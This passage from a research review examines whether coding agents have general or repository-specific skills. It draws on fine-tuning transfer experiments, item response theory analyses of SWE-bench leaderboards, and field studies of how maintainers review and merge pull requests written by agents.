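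Comparing whole datasets is a poor substitute, because they differ in many ways besides variety. Yang and colleagues' model, trained on about 500 SWE-smith trajectories, scored 28.2% on Verified, against 20.6% for a model trained on SWE-Gym's 11 repositories. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) trained a different base model on each dataset with the same procedure, and the SWE-smith version scored slightly lower. It attributes the difference to SWE-smith's use of artificial bugs, since SWE-Gym uses real issues. The base model may also matter. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) found that training on SWE-smith data produced 32.6% with Qwen 2.5 but only about 25% with the newer Qwen 3.

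### Specialising in one repository

Researchers can also train a model on a single repository to measure how much familiarity with it helps. Yang and colleagues did this with SymPy, using a version of the code from just before 2022. They mechanically created 1,276 bugs in it and collected 700 trajectories for training. They then tested the models on the 22 SymPy tasks in Verified that date from 2022 or later, so the training code could not contain the fixes.

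| Model | Without SymPy training | With SymPy training |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, 700 trajectories from 100 repositories or from SymPy alone | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| 32B, already trained on SWE-smith, before and after 700 SymPy trajectories | 33.3% | 42.4% |

The researchers describe the loss in general performance as slight in both cases. The 7B comparison is fairer because both copies were trained on the same amount of data, whereas the specialised 32B model had 700 extra trajectories. Neither gain is firm evidence because there were only 22 tasks, so 7.6 points is fewer than two tasks and 9.1 points is two.

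Shen and colleagues ran a larger test with Qwen 3-32B, using a method that doesn't need a project's tests. A stronger model makes a change near a randomly chosen function, writes a description of the change, and then tries to reproduce it from the description alone. The table compares training on one target repository with training on 10,000 trajectories from a pool of 121 projects outside SWE-bench. Each score is the average of three evaluation runs with different random seeds.

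| Training data | Django (231 tasks) | SymPy (75 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Other projects | 45.6% | 48.9% |
| Target repository, unfiltered | 49.9% | 46.7% |
| Target repository, without long edits | 52.2% | 51.1% |

Specialisation clearly helped on Django. In a separate comparison with 1,500 training trajectories per model, models trained entirely or mostly on Django also did significantly better on Django tasks than models trained on other projects. On SymPy, the specialised model did better only after the researchers removed trajectories with long edits. They compared several filters on the same benchmark tasks, so the best result for each repository may be partly luck.

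Some of the Django gain may also come from memorized fixes. Shen and colleagues did not train on the benchmark's issues or solutions, but they used five versions of Django spanning the whole period the test tasks cover. The later versions contain the repaired code for many of the earlier tasks. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem with their cutoff date.

Xie and colleagues trained one model on 500 function-finding trajectories from the 12 SWE-bench projects, and it did no better on SWE-bench than models trained on other projects. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Django result. The 500 trajectories average about 42 per project, and they teach a model to find code more than to change it. A model trained on 8,000 trajectories from one project can learn much more about how that project works. The test also had only 50 tasks, so it could have missed a gain of a few points.

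Even the larger estimates of the gain from specialising in one repository are smaller than the gain from general training. Qwen 3-32B scored 24.4% on Verified before training and 46.6% after Shen and colleagues trained it on other projects. Specialising in Django then added four to seven percentage points on Django tasks.

### Other languages and other kinds of work

The improvement from SWE-smith hardly carried over to other programming languages. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has no Python tasks, the trained 32B model scored 8.4% and the original model 6.5%, a difference of about six of the 300 tasks. Yang and colleagues noticed that the trained model sometimes wrote Python-like code in projects that used another language. Its training tasks came from 128 repositories, but all of them were in Python.

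Training on one type of task can even make a model worse at another. Xie and colleagues compared several versions of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on Verified and on SWT-Bench, where the agent writes tests that reveal a bug. Training on SWE-Gym's issues raised the Verified score from 7.0% to 20.6% but lowered the SWT-Bench score from 9.0% to 2.8%. Training on R2E-Gym, another set of issue-solving tasks, had a similar effect, while training on SWE-smith's data raised both scores. SWE-smith has far more repositories than the other two, but its tasks and trajectories also differ, so the variety of repositories may not explain the better result.

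Some skills carry over to different work. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 48,000 software engineering trajectories, and its score on Terminal-Bench rose from 10.3% to 22.1%. Training instead on just 291 trajectories from their own repair tasks, which match the benchmark more closely, raised it to 32.4%, and training on both sets raised it to 38.9%.

### What "held out" leaves in

In these studies, a repository counts as held out if the researchers left it out of fine-tuning. The base model may still have learned from it earlier, and the memory experiments suggest that this is common for all 12 SWE-bench repositories.

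The comparisons between numbers of repositories are still fair, because every copy starts with the same earlier knowledge, but that knowledge limits what researchers can conclude about unfamiliar software. Fine-tuning may teach a model to better use what it already knows about Django, for instance by opening the right file instead of guessing at a fix. If so, the same training might help less with a company's private code. Researchers could check this by testing the same trained models on private repositories, or on projects that began after the base model's training ended.

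A training set that leaves out a repository can also still include related projects. SWE-smith's training projects include Django Channels and django-money, which extend Django, and Jinja, which Flask uses to build web pages. Its final training set has 110 trajectories from astroid, the library that Pylint uses to analyse code, and 320 from pandas, which xarray and seaborn depend on. A model can learn a good deal about how Django projects work without training on any tasks from Django itself.

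*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its 1,058 training tasks do not overlap with Verified, Multilingual or Pro, but they come from only ten repositories. Pandas supplies 38% of them and NumPy another 15%, so the effective number of repositories is about 4.9. Both libraries are central to the scientific Python projects in Verified.

### Learning to use the tools

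A model can also improve because it has learned to operate the scaffold. Badertdinov and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the same base model that Yang and colleagues trained, resolved 4.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model often invented the output of its commands or repeated formatting errors until the run ended. A model that stops making these mistakes will solve more tasks even if it understands software no better.

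When Xie and colleagues removed the file-editing step from their function-finding exercise and had the model put its plan in a message instead, most of the exercise's benefit on SWE-bench disappeared. In another experiment, they trained a model on successful trajectories from OpenAI's o3-mini, which often put its reasoning and its commands in separate turns. The trained model learned to write reasoning and stopped calling tools. When the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the command that followed it, training on the same trajectories improved the model's score.

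The skill can also depend on one scaffold. Shen and colleagues report that their model does much worse with a different scaffold, or even with small changes in the format of tool results. *Orchard* (2026) collects trajectories from two scaffolds, which might make a model less dependent on either. Testing every trained model in a scaffold it hasn't used would be a stronger check.

Tool use is unlikely to explain all of the results. In the experiments that vary only the number of repositories, every copy of the model is trained with the same tools and on the same number of trajectories. More varied projects might still teach a model to use those tools more reliably, but the copies don't differ in whether they have learned the format.

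Newer base models also have less to learn about using tools. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) started with a model that already scored 47.9% on Terminal-Bench 2. Training it on failed attempts, which show the same scaffold in use, left it at 46.8%, so practice with the format alone did not raise its score. The same amount of training on successful attempts gave better results.

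### Transfer and the three explanations

These results are evidence for some general coding ability, because training on one group of Python projects improves performance on another. But this ability includes searching a project, editing files and not getting stuck repeating the same actions, as well as understanding code. The improvement also shrank or disappeared when the language or the type of task changed. The models in these experiments mostly have between 7 and 35 billion parameters and score far below today's leading models, which stopped making most of the basic mistakes in searching and editing long ago. Training on more repositories might therefore help a leading model less, or help it in different ways.

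Familiarity with a repository also raises a model's score on it. The best estimate of this effect is the gain of four to seven points on Django, although part of that gain may come from code that already contained the fixes. The estimate also excludes the effect of what the base model already knew about Django, so it doesn't measure the total value of familiarity.

The experiments provide the least evidence about separate domain skills, because adding repositories usually adds domains too, and researchers have mostly not varied the two separately. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* comes closer to separating them, with 46 test tasks from software families that contributed no training data. But neither the original model nor the trained one completed any task in three of the domains, so those results can't show whether skill transfers there.

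A better test would keep the number of trajectories and repositories the same and change only the domains. One copy of a model could train on web frameworks, data libraries and testing frameworks, and another on a mixture that also includes database engines. Both would then attempt tasks from database engines and other projects that were new to both. If the second copy did better only on the database tasks, the extra skill would be specific to databases.

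## Statistical analysis of leaderboards

The SWE-bench team publishes the result of every leaderboard run on every task, so researchers can look for separate skills in more than a hundred agents without training or running any themselves. The results form a table with a row for each run and a column for each task, with 1 if the agent resolved the task and 0 if it did not. School exams produce the same kind of table, which psychologists analyse with item response theory, a family of statistical models that place test takers' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale.

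### The Rasch model

In the simplest of these, the Rasch model, an agent's chance of success depends only on the difference between its ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, b:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The log-odds of success equal θ − b, the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. Suppose agent A has an ability of 1 and agent B an ability of 0, and both attempt an easy task and a hard one.

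| | Easy task (b = −1) | Hard task (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A (θ = 1) | 88% | 50% |
| Agent B (θ = 0) | 73% | 27% |

A leads by 15 points on the easy task and 23 on the hard one, but the gap in log-odds is exactly 1 on both. In practice, statistical software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of results. The predictions depend only on the differences between these values. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

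The Rasch model assumes that the better agent has the better chance on every task, so it cannot represent an agent that is stronger than another on databases but weaker on websites. In terms of the earlier formula, θ combines an agent's general ability with its average domain skill and average familiarity with the repositories. Researchers have to extend the model to look for separate skills.

### Are some repositories harder than others?

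Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted an extended Rasch model to 166 runs on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The extended model divides each task's difficulty into a part shared by all tasks from the same repository and a part specific to that task. Teams submitted the runs between October 2023 and September 2026. Their resolve rates ranged from 0.4% to 79.2%, so the data include none of the scores above 90% that companies now report.

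A task's repository explains 7% of the variance in difficulty. Some of that is chance, because dividing 500 tasks into 12 groups at random would explain about 2% on average. Scikit-learn tasks are clearly easier than tasks from astropy, the baseline. The other repositories differ less clearly from astropy.

Two common model-selection criteria give opposite results on whether to include the repository, which adds 11 parameters. Both reward a closer fit and penalise extra parameters. Including the repository improves the Akaike criterion (AIC), which has a penalty of 2 per parameter, by 13 points. It worsens the Bayesian criterion (BIC), which has a penalty of about 11 per parameter for a table of 83,000 results, by 89 points. The BIC penalty is arguably too strict here, since the repository varies between 500 tasks, not between 83,000 independent results. But BIC would still be worse with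 the repository if the penalty were based on 500 observations.

An agent's chance of success depends much more on which issue it gets within a repository than on whether the repository is Django or SymPy. This may not apply to a suite with more varied software.

An older analysis makes the differences between repositories look larger. *DARS* (2025), which studied a way for coding agents to retry their actions, found that models solved 65% to 75% of the seaborn and Requests tasks in SWE-bench Lite but only 30% to 40% of those from astropy and Sphinx. It interprets this as a sign that models struggle with specialised scientific tools and documentation systems. However, seaborn and Requests are among the smallest sources of SWE-bench tasks, so a few easy issues could account for their high scores. If every model does badly on astropy, the simplest explanation is that its tasks are hard.

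### How much of an agent's ability comes from the model?

A special skill could come from either the model or the scaffold, so Bulut also divided each run's ability into parts for the model, the scaffold and that particular combination. The shares below are each part's contribution to the variance in ability between runs. Bulut repeated the analysis on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks and usually five attempts at each.

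| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, where models and scaffolds cross | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models and scaffolds cross | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a company runs its own model in its own scaffold and nobody else uses either, there is no way to separate the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's. The second row includes only models that ran in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran at least two models. This comparison is fairer, but it covers only 10 models and 10 scaffolds, and the 95% interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%. The result is similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where scaffolds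 have many more models in common.

These shares depend on how different the models are. The Verified leaderboard covers three years of rapid progress, so its models vary widely and scaffold choice seems minor by comparison. Scaffold choice can matter more among closely matched models. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks depending on which of nine scaffolds it ran in, a range of 29.8 percentage points, while the top thirty entries on the leaderboard were only 8.8 points apart.

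The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. In Bulut's comparison, a scaffold from the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in it, compared with 38% or 39% in two other scaffolds. Liu and colleagues tested nine such cases and found significant interactions in six. However, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, found that the sum of a model's ability and a scaffold's ability predicted results as well as any other formula they tried. Bulut's analysis largely reconciles the two findings. The interaction is real, but small enough that adding the two abilities is a good approximation. Some of the measured interaction also comes from luck and from different versions of scaffolds with the same name.

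### One ability scale for four benchmarks

Ge and colleagues used this addition to put SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO on one scale. In GSO, an agent has to make a program run at least 95% as fast as an expert's optimised version. Few agents appear on more than one of these leaderboards, but many models do, so the shared models link the benchmarks.

The researchers then tested whether results on three of the benchmarks could predict results on the fourth:

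1. They estimated the abilities of models and scaffolds, and the difficulties of tasks, from the three benchmarks.
2. They had language models rate each task on 15 features, such as the complexity of the fix and how much specialist knowledge it required.
3. They fitted a regression that converts these ratings into a difficulty.
4. They used it to estimate the difficulty of every task in the fourth benchmark, and from that each agent's chance of success.

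The predictions were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. The baseline below predicts each model's average success rate for every task. The upper bound comes from a version fitted to the results of all four benchmarks, including the results it had to predict.

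| Benchmark left out | Baseline | Best prediction | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

In both cases, the best prediction covers a little over a third of the distance from the baseline to the upper bound. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the estimates of task difficulty rather than from abilities that fail to carry over. Even when Ge and colleagues predicted results on new tasks within a single benchmark, where they had estimated the agents' abilities from the same kind of work, the best AUC was only 0.763 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.787 for GSO.

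When the researchers fitted a separate scale to each benchmark, which gives an upper bound, the equivalent figures were 0.918 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.916 for GSO. Giving each model one ability for all four benchmarks therefore barely lowered the figures, although GSO is about speed and SWE-bench Pro is mostly about fixing bugs and adding features.

This is weaker evidence for general coding ability than it seems, because AUC is a poor way to detect separate skills. It mainly measures whether the predictions separate easy tasks from hard ones. Bulut found that ranking the tasks within a run by how many other runs had resolved them gives an AUC of 0.92, without any information about the agent. An agent could be noticeably better at optimisation than at fixing bugs without changing the AUC much.

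### Why shared familiarity is invisible

Like results by domain, results by repository would be evidence of separate skills only if they showed an interaction, in this case between agent and repository. In both hypothetical cases below, SymPy tasks are harder than Django tasks by the same average amount in log-odds.

| | Django | SymPy |
|---|---|---|
| **Repositories differ only in difficulty** | | |
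| Agent A | 88% | 50% |
| Agent B | 73% | 27% |
| **Agents also have different skills** | | |
| Agent A | 88% | 27% |
| Agent B | 73% | 50% |

In the first case, A is better at everything, while in the second, A is better at Django and B is better at SymPy. Bulut's 7% measures only the average difference between the columns, which is the same in both cases.

Familiarity with a repository can also distort the estimates of difficulty and ability. Suppose that every model has trained on SymPy, and that this adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success on each of its tasks. The log-odds are then θ + 0.5 − b, which is the same as θ − (b − 0.5), so SymPy's tasks look easier. If every model has the same advantage in all 12 repositories, all the tasks look easier and the estimated differences between agents do not change. If one model is more familiar with all 12 repositories than the others are, it appears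 to have more ability.

Familiarity shows up as an interaction only if it differs across both agents and repositories. Scikit-learn's tasks may be easy because its issues are simple or because every model knows scikit-learn well, and the leaderboard results would look the same either way. This is a serious limitation because the memory experiments suggest that familiarity with these repositories is widespread.

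### A test for separate skills

To test for the interaction, researchers can add one term to the Rasch model:

log-odds of success = θₐ + uₐᵣ − bⱼ

Here θₐ is the ability of agent a, bⱼ is the difficulty of task j, and uₐᵣ is how much better or worse the agent does in the task's repository, r, than its ability and the task's difficulty would predict. The values of u have a mean of zero and a variance estimated from the data. If that variance is close to zero, the agents' relative strengths are much the same in every repository. If u has a standard deviation of 0.5, an agent with a 50% chance on a typical task would have about a 62% chance on an equally difficult task from a repository where its u is one standard deviation above zero.

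A large variance would not show whether the agents differ in domain skill or in familiarity. That requires a term for the application domain, d:

log-odds of success = θₐ + vₐd + uₐᵣ − bⱼ

An agent's advantage belongs in v if it does unusually well on every database engine, and in u if it does so on only one. Separating the two requires several repositories in each domain, which Verified has for scientific libraries but hardly for web software. Even with enough repositories, v would include familiarity with database engines if one company had trained its models on them more than its competitors had.

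Bulut's analysis has no such terms, but the same software could fit them to the public data. The estimates for individual agents would be rough. An agent that resolves about half of the 19 pytest tasks could have a true rate from about 30% to 70%. The overall variance of u would be easier to estimate, because the estimate would use every run and every repository.

Two other problems could produce a false interaction. First, some tasks separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply than others. If Django has more of these tasks, strong agents will lead by more on Django and seem to have a special skill there. A "two-parameter" model can correct for this by multiplying θ − b by a separate slope for each task, and Bulut found that it fits the Verified results better than the Rasch model.

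The other problem is missing data, because the leaderboard counts tasks the agent never attempted as unresolved. A scaffold that failed to install Matplotlib would appear to lack plotting skill. Bulut removed two runs with broken result files, one of which marked every task as unresolved although the agent's reported score was 69.6%. Including these runs would have raised the variance between combinations of model and scaffold more than fivefold.

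Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) use a different test in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. For each pair of benchmarks, they hide 20% of the results and predict them in two ways, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. If separate abilities predict the hidden results better, the benchmarks probably measure different things. Researchers could use the same test to compare repositories such as Django and SymPy, with 75 tasks from each. But each separate estimate would use half as much data and be noisier, so a real but modest difference in skill might not improve the predictions.

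Desai and colleagues applied their methods to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Two benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked models about as similarly as two benchmarks for the same capability. All the tasks needed only a single response, so the study included no coding agents.

### Do the leading agents solve the same tasks?

If agents had very different skills, the best ones would solve different tasks. Liu and colleagues checked this with 134 submissions to the Verified leaderboard. The top ten all resolved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, and their results differed on the other 164. In a typical pair among the 16 best submissions, the stronger agent resolved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one resolved, compared with the 77.4% expected if each agent's successes had fallen on random tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents'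 strengths are not complementary.

The random comparison is a weak test, though, because it ignores that some tasks are easier for all agents. A better comparison is with agents that have identical skills. Suppose ten such agents each have a 97% chance of solving each of 370 easy tasks, a 50% chance for each of 60 medium tasks and a 3% chance for each of 70 hard ones.

| | Actual top ten | Ten imaginary agents with identical skills |
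|---|---|---|
| Tasks that all ten resolve | 285 | 273 |
| Tasks that none resolves | 51 | 52 |
| Tasks that at least one resolves | 449 | 448 |
| Typical overlap between two agents | 93.5% (16 best submissions) | 93% |

The imaginary agents match the real ones closely, so luck and differences in difficulty are enough to explain the pattern. Separate skills could still exist, since other assumptions could fit equally well, but there is no obvious sign of them. Shared familiarity would also produce this overlap. Some of the top entries may run the same language model in different scaffolds, which would make them more alike than independently developed agents.

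The leaderboard distinguishes poorly between the best agents. Liu and colleagues calculated its internal consistency, which measures how consistently different tasks favour the same agents, with 1 being perfect consistency. It was 0.994 for all 134 submissions but only 0.475 for the top ten. None of the 29 pairs of adjacent submissions in the top thirty differed significantly in overall score. If 500 tasks cannot separate two agents overall, the 19 from pytest are very unlikely to show which works better on testing frameworks.

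### Correlations between benchmarks

Other researchers compare total benchmark scores instead of results on single tasks. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings of models and 0 means unrelated rankings. Benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics, ranked models almost as similarly as benchmarks in the same category did. The median correlation was 0.68 across categories and 0.79 within them.

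Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. The correlations could be much weaker among models from the same few months, which are the ones people usually choose between.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's general capability index. The method resembles item response theory but uses each benchmark's total score instead of scores on individual tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a single capability scale to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and acknowledge that no single number fully describes a model. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

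Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better on software benchmarks than their general index would predict. The calculation, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps the difficulty of each benchmark fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from its software scores alone. A gap between the two estimates is an interaction between model and field. Such a gap shows that companies can make models relatively stronger in one broad field, but not that models have separate skills for different kinds of software. The same method could compare database tasks with web tasks if enough models had attempted both.

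Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. This first component captured about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it, including SWE-bench Verified, GSO and the coding test Aider polyglot. The article offers two explanations for this shared pattern. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance on every kind of task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The second component, which was only borderline significant, mostly separated Claude models from the rest, and the article treats this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

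The correlations can't rule out the possibility that companies improve coding agents' skills in all domains at once.

Factor analysis, a related method for inferring hidden abilities from correlated scores, has given similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and a test of scientific coding, and also found only one factor by the usual criteria. Both studies took their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent confirmations.

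Zhu's study also shows why such a result is easy to overinterpret. A model's release date explained half of the variation in the main factor, so much of this apparent general ability may be the progress of the whole industry. When Zhu predicted a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other 11, three factors gave better predictions than one. The advantage was small and disappeared with some prediction methods, but it suggests that the scores reflect more than one ability even when a standard test finds only one.

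Models can rank differently on different coding benchmarks. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compared the rankings of ten models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Kimi K2 ranked fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Gemma 4 26B ranked ninth and sixth. The comparison covers only ten models, and the benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their software, so it provides little evidence about the effect of domain. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* calls for factor studies specifically of coding ability, which would need scores for many models on many separate groups of coding tasks.

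### Too few test takers

Psychologists developed item response theory for exams with thousands of students and perhaps a few dozen questions. AI benchmarks instead have hundreds of tasks and often only a few dozen models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the theory in this setting using simulated results with known model abilities and task difficulties, under 18,000 conditions. Some traditional estimation methods became impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle them, but gave unreliable rankings and estimates of task difficulty when there were few models or when the models' abilities were unevenly distributed.

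Bulut's 166 runs are a fairly large sample by these standards, but many share a model or a scaffold, so they are less varied than 166 unrelated runs would be. To check the method, Bulut simulated leaderboards with 15 models and six scaffolds and recovered the difficulties and abilities well, but the simulations did not include agents that were better in some repositories than in others. Anyone planning to rely on an estimate of that interaction between agent and repository should first simulate it, with as few tasks for pytest and Flask as the real benchmark has, to find out how large a difference in skill the data could detect.

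## Coding agents in working repositories

All the scores discussed so far come from benchmarks that use hidden tests to determine whether an agent has succeeded, but in a working repository a person usually makes that judgment. A maintainer may reject a change that passes every test if it is hard to read, breaks the project's conventions or duplicates existing code. An agent's results can therefore vary between repositories because its code is better in some of them, or because some maintainers are stricter.

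### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026 the evaluation group METR compared the two standards on the same patches. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for the benchmark's 95 tasks from those projects. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

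Maintainers also disagree about what good code is, so METR had them review 47 of the developers' original fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the models scored an average of 24.2 points lower than on the automated tests (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. It counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. This seems fair, because when the maintainers checked 31 such patches for 27 issues, they found valid solutions to only one issue.

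The size of the adjusted gap is less certain than its standard error indicates, because METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. That baseline is based on 47 patches and has a standard error of about seven points.

The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, and others only for poor code quality. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete half of the time. GPT-5 came second of the five models when judged by the automated tests, at 39 minutes, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50. It tied for last at two minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions, while Sonnet 4.5 still led at eight. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models, which may have caused its drop in rank. The time estimates are rough because Verified's tasks vary little in length.

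The gap also differed between projects:

| Repository | Tasks | Maintainers | Gap between test score and adjusted acceptance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 32 | 2 | 18.3 points | 4.6 |
| Sphinx | 44 | 1 | 23.3 points | 4.1 |
| pytest | 19 | 1 | 43.1 points | 5.2 |

The pytest gap is larger than the others by about three standard errors or more. Those standard errors are probably too small, since they treat patches as independent even when several models attempted the same task. Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear. The models may write worse code for pytest specifically or for testing frameworks in general (this benchmark can't distinguish the two), or the one maintainer who reviewed pytest's patches may have been unusually strict.

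METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to review comments, as human contributors normally can, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, so newer models might do better. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the review easier on the agents.

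### How much results depend on the repository

METR's maintainers made hypothetical decisions about old issues. To study real decisions, many researchers use the dataset in *AIDev* (2026), which contains about 930,000 pull requests from five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 public GitHub repositories.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) uses part of this dataset to measure how much a pull request's outcome depends on the repository that receives it. The data cover 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. The pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, so the agents are far behind current ones.

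The main outcome is the time from opening a pull request to merging or closing it. Russo illustrates the method with two imaginary repositories. Three pull requests from agents take 1, 2 and 4 hours to resolve in repository A, and three others take 20, 40 and 80 hours in repository B. Within each repository, the longest wait is four times the shortest, but typical waits in B are 20 times as long as in A, so most of the variation is between the repositories.

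A multilevel model makes the same separation in real data:

log(1 + hours) = average + measured properties + u + e

The measured properties include the size of the change, the type of task, the agent, and the repository's language and popularity. After allowing for these, u is how much slower or faster the repository is than average, with variance τ², and e is the remaining variation between pull requests in the same repository, with variance σ². The intraclass correlation is the share of this variance that lies between repositories:

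ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

In the example, the ICC is about 0.9. If the typical waits stayed the same but the longest wait in each repository were 50 times the shortest, the ICC would fall to about 0.5. A low ICC can therefore mean either that repositories are alike or that waits within each one vary widely, so Russo reports both variances.

Across 392 repositories with at least ten real agent pull requests each, the ICC was 0.39 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.52). About two-fifths of the variation was between repositories, even after accounting for the measured properties. Removing one influential repository lowered the estimate to 0.31.

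### Agents and people in the same repositories

Human contributors also wait longer in some projects than in others, so Russo compared 10,623 agent pull requests with 36,102 human ones in the same 280 repositories. The variance between repositories was 1.09 for agents and 0.62 for people, a ratio of 1.76 (95% interval 1.41 to 2.18). When waits last several hours, agents typically wait about 2.8 times as long in a repository one standard deviation slower than average as in an average one, and people wait about 2.2 times as long.

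For rejection, the ratio was 2.39 (1.71 to 3.47). If a typical repository rejected 25% of pull requests from each group, Russo's estimates imply that a repository one standard deviation stricter would reject about 50% of agents' pull requests and 40% of people's.

These outcomes reflect review practice as well as code quality. Of the merged agent pull requests in the dataset, developers or bots merged 57.7% within six minutes of opening. In the matched repositories, 9.6% of agent pull requests were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. A quick merge may mean the code was excellent, or that a developer accepted an agent's work without reading it. Rejections can be equally uninformative about code quality. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of human ones,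 and that most rejections were due to the project's circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change.

Russo looked for reasons why repositories differ more for agents than for people. Only seven of 316 repositories had written rules about agent contributions in force, too few to test whether such rules mattered. The role of the developer who started the agent explained at most about a tenth of the variation between repositories. Pull request size also varied more between repositories for agents than for people. Authors determine the size before anyone reviews the code, so part of the difference may arise before review.

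Another possible reason is that repositories use different agents. Of the 392 repositories, 285 had pull requests from only one of the five agents, so a repository's results could reflect the agent its developers chose. The ICC was 0.21 in repositories with several agents and 0.47 in those with one.

Russo also did not control for application domain, so some of the variation might come from the kind of software. But a slow or strict project can affect every agent equally. As with benchmark results, only a change in the agents' relative performance from project to project would suggest separate skills. Testing for that in the field requires several agents in the same repository, which only 107 of the 392 repositories had.

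### Acceptance by kind of software

No published field study appears to compare agents' acceptance rates across build tools, database engines, data libraries and testing frameworks. The closest evidence covers one kind of software, infrastructure as code, which consists of files that describe servers, networks and permissions so that a tool such as Terraform can set them up automatically.

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 such pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. They call an agent "silent" when its traces appear in the commits of a pull request that a developer or bot opened. Projects merged 87.4% of silent-agent pull requests and 78.9% of human ones. But within the same repository, after adjusting for size, tool and date, the merge rate for silent-agent pull requests was 4.0 percentage points lower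 than for human ones.

Silent agents did worse than people within the same repositories but appeared to do better when all repositories were combined, because developers used them more in repositories that accept most contributions. Those repositories merged 86.2% of human pull requests, while other repositories merged 75.6%.

Barrak and colleagues also divided the changes by the kind of resource they affected. Silent agents' pull requests did at most about three points worse than human ones in the same repositories on almost every kind, including storage and databases, networks and computing resources. The exception was files that manage the infrastructure tools themselves, where the gap was 4.8 points. This suggests that acceptance varies little between these parts of infrastructure work, but setting up a database is very different from writing its query planner.

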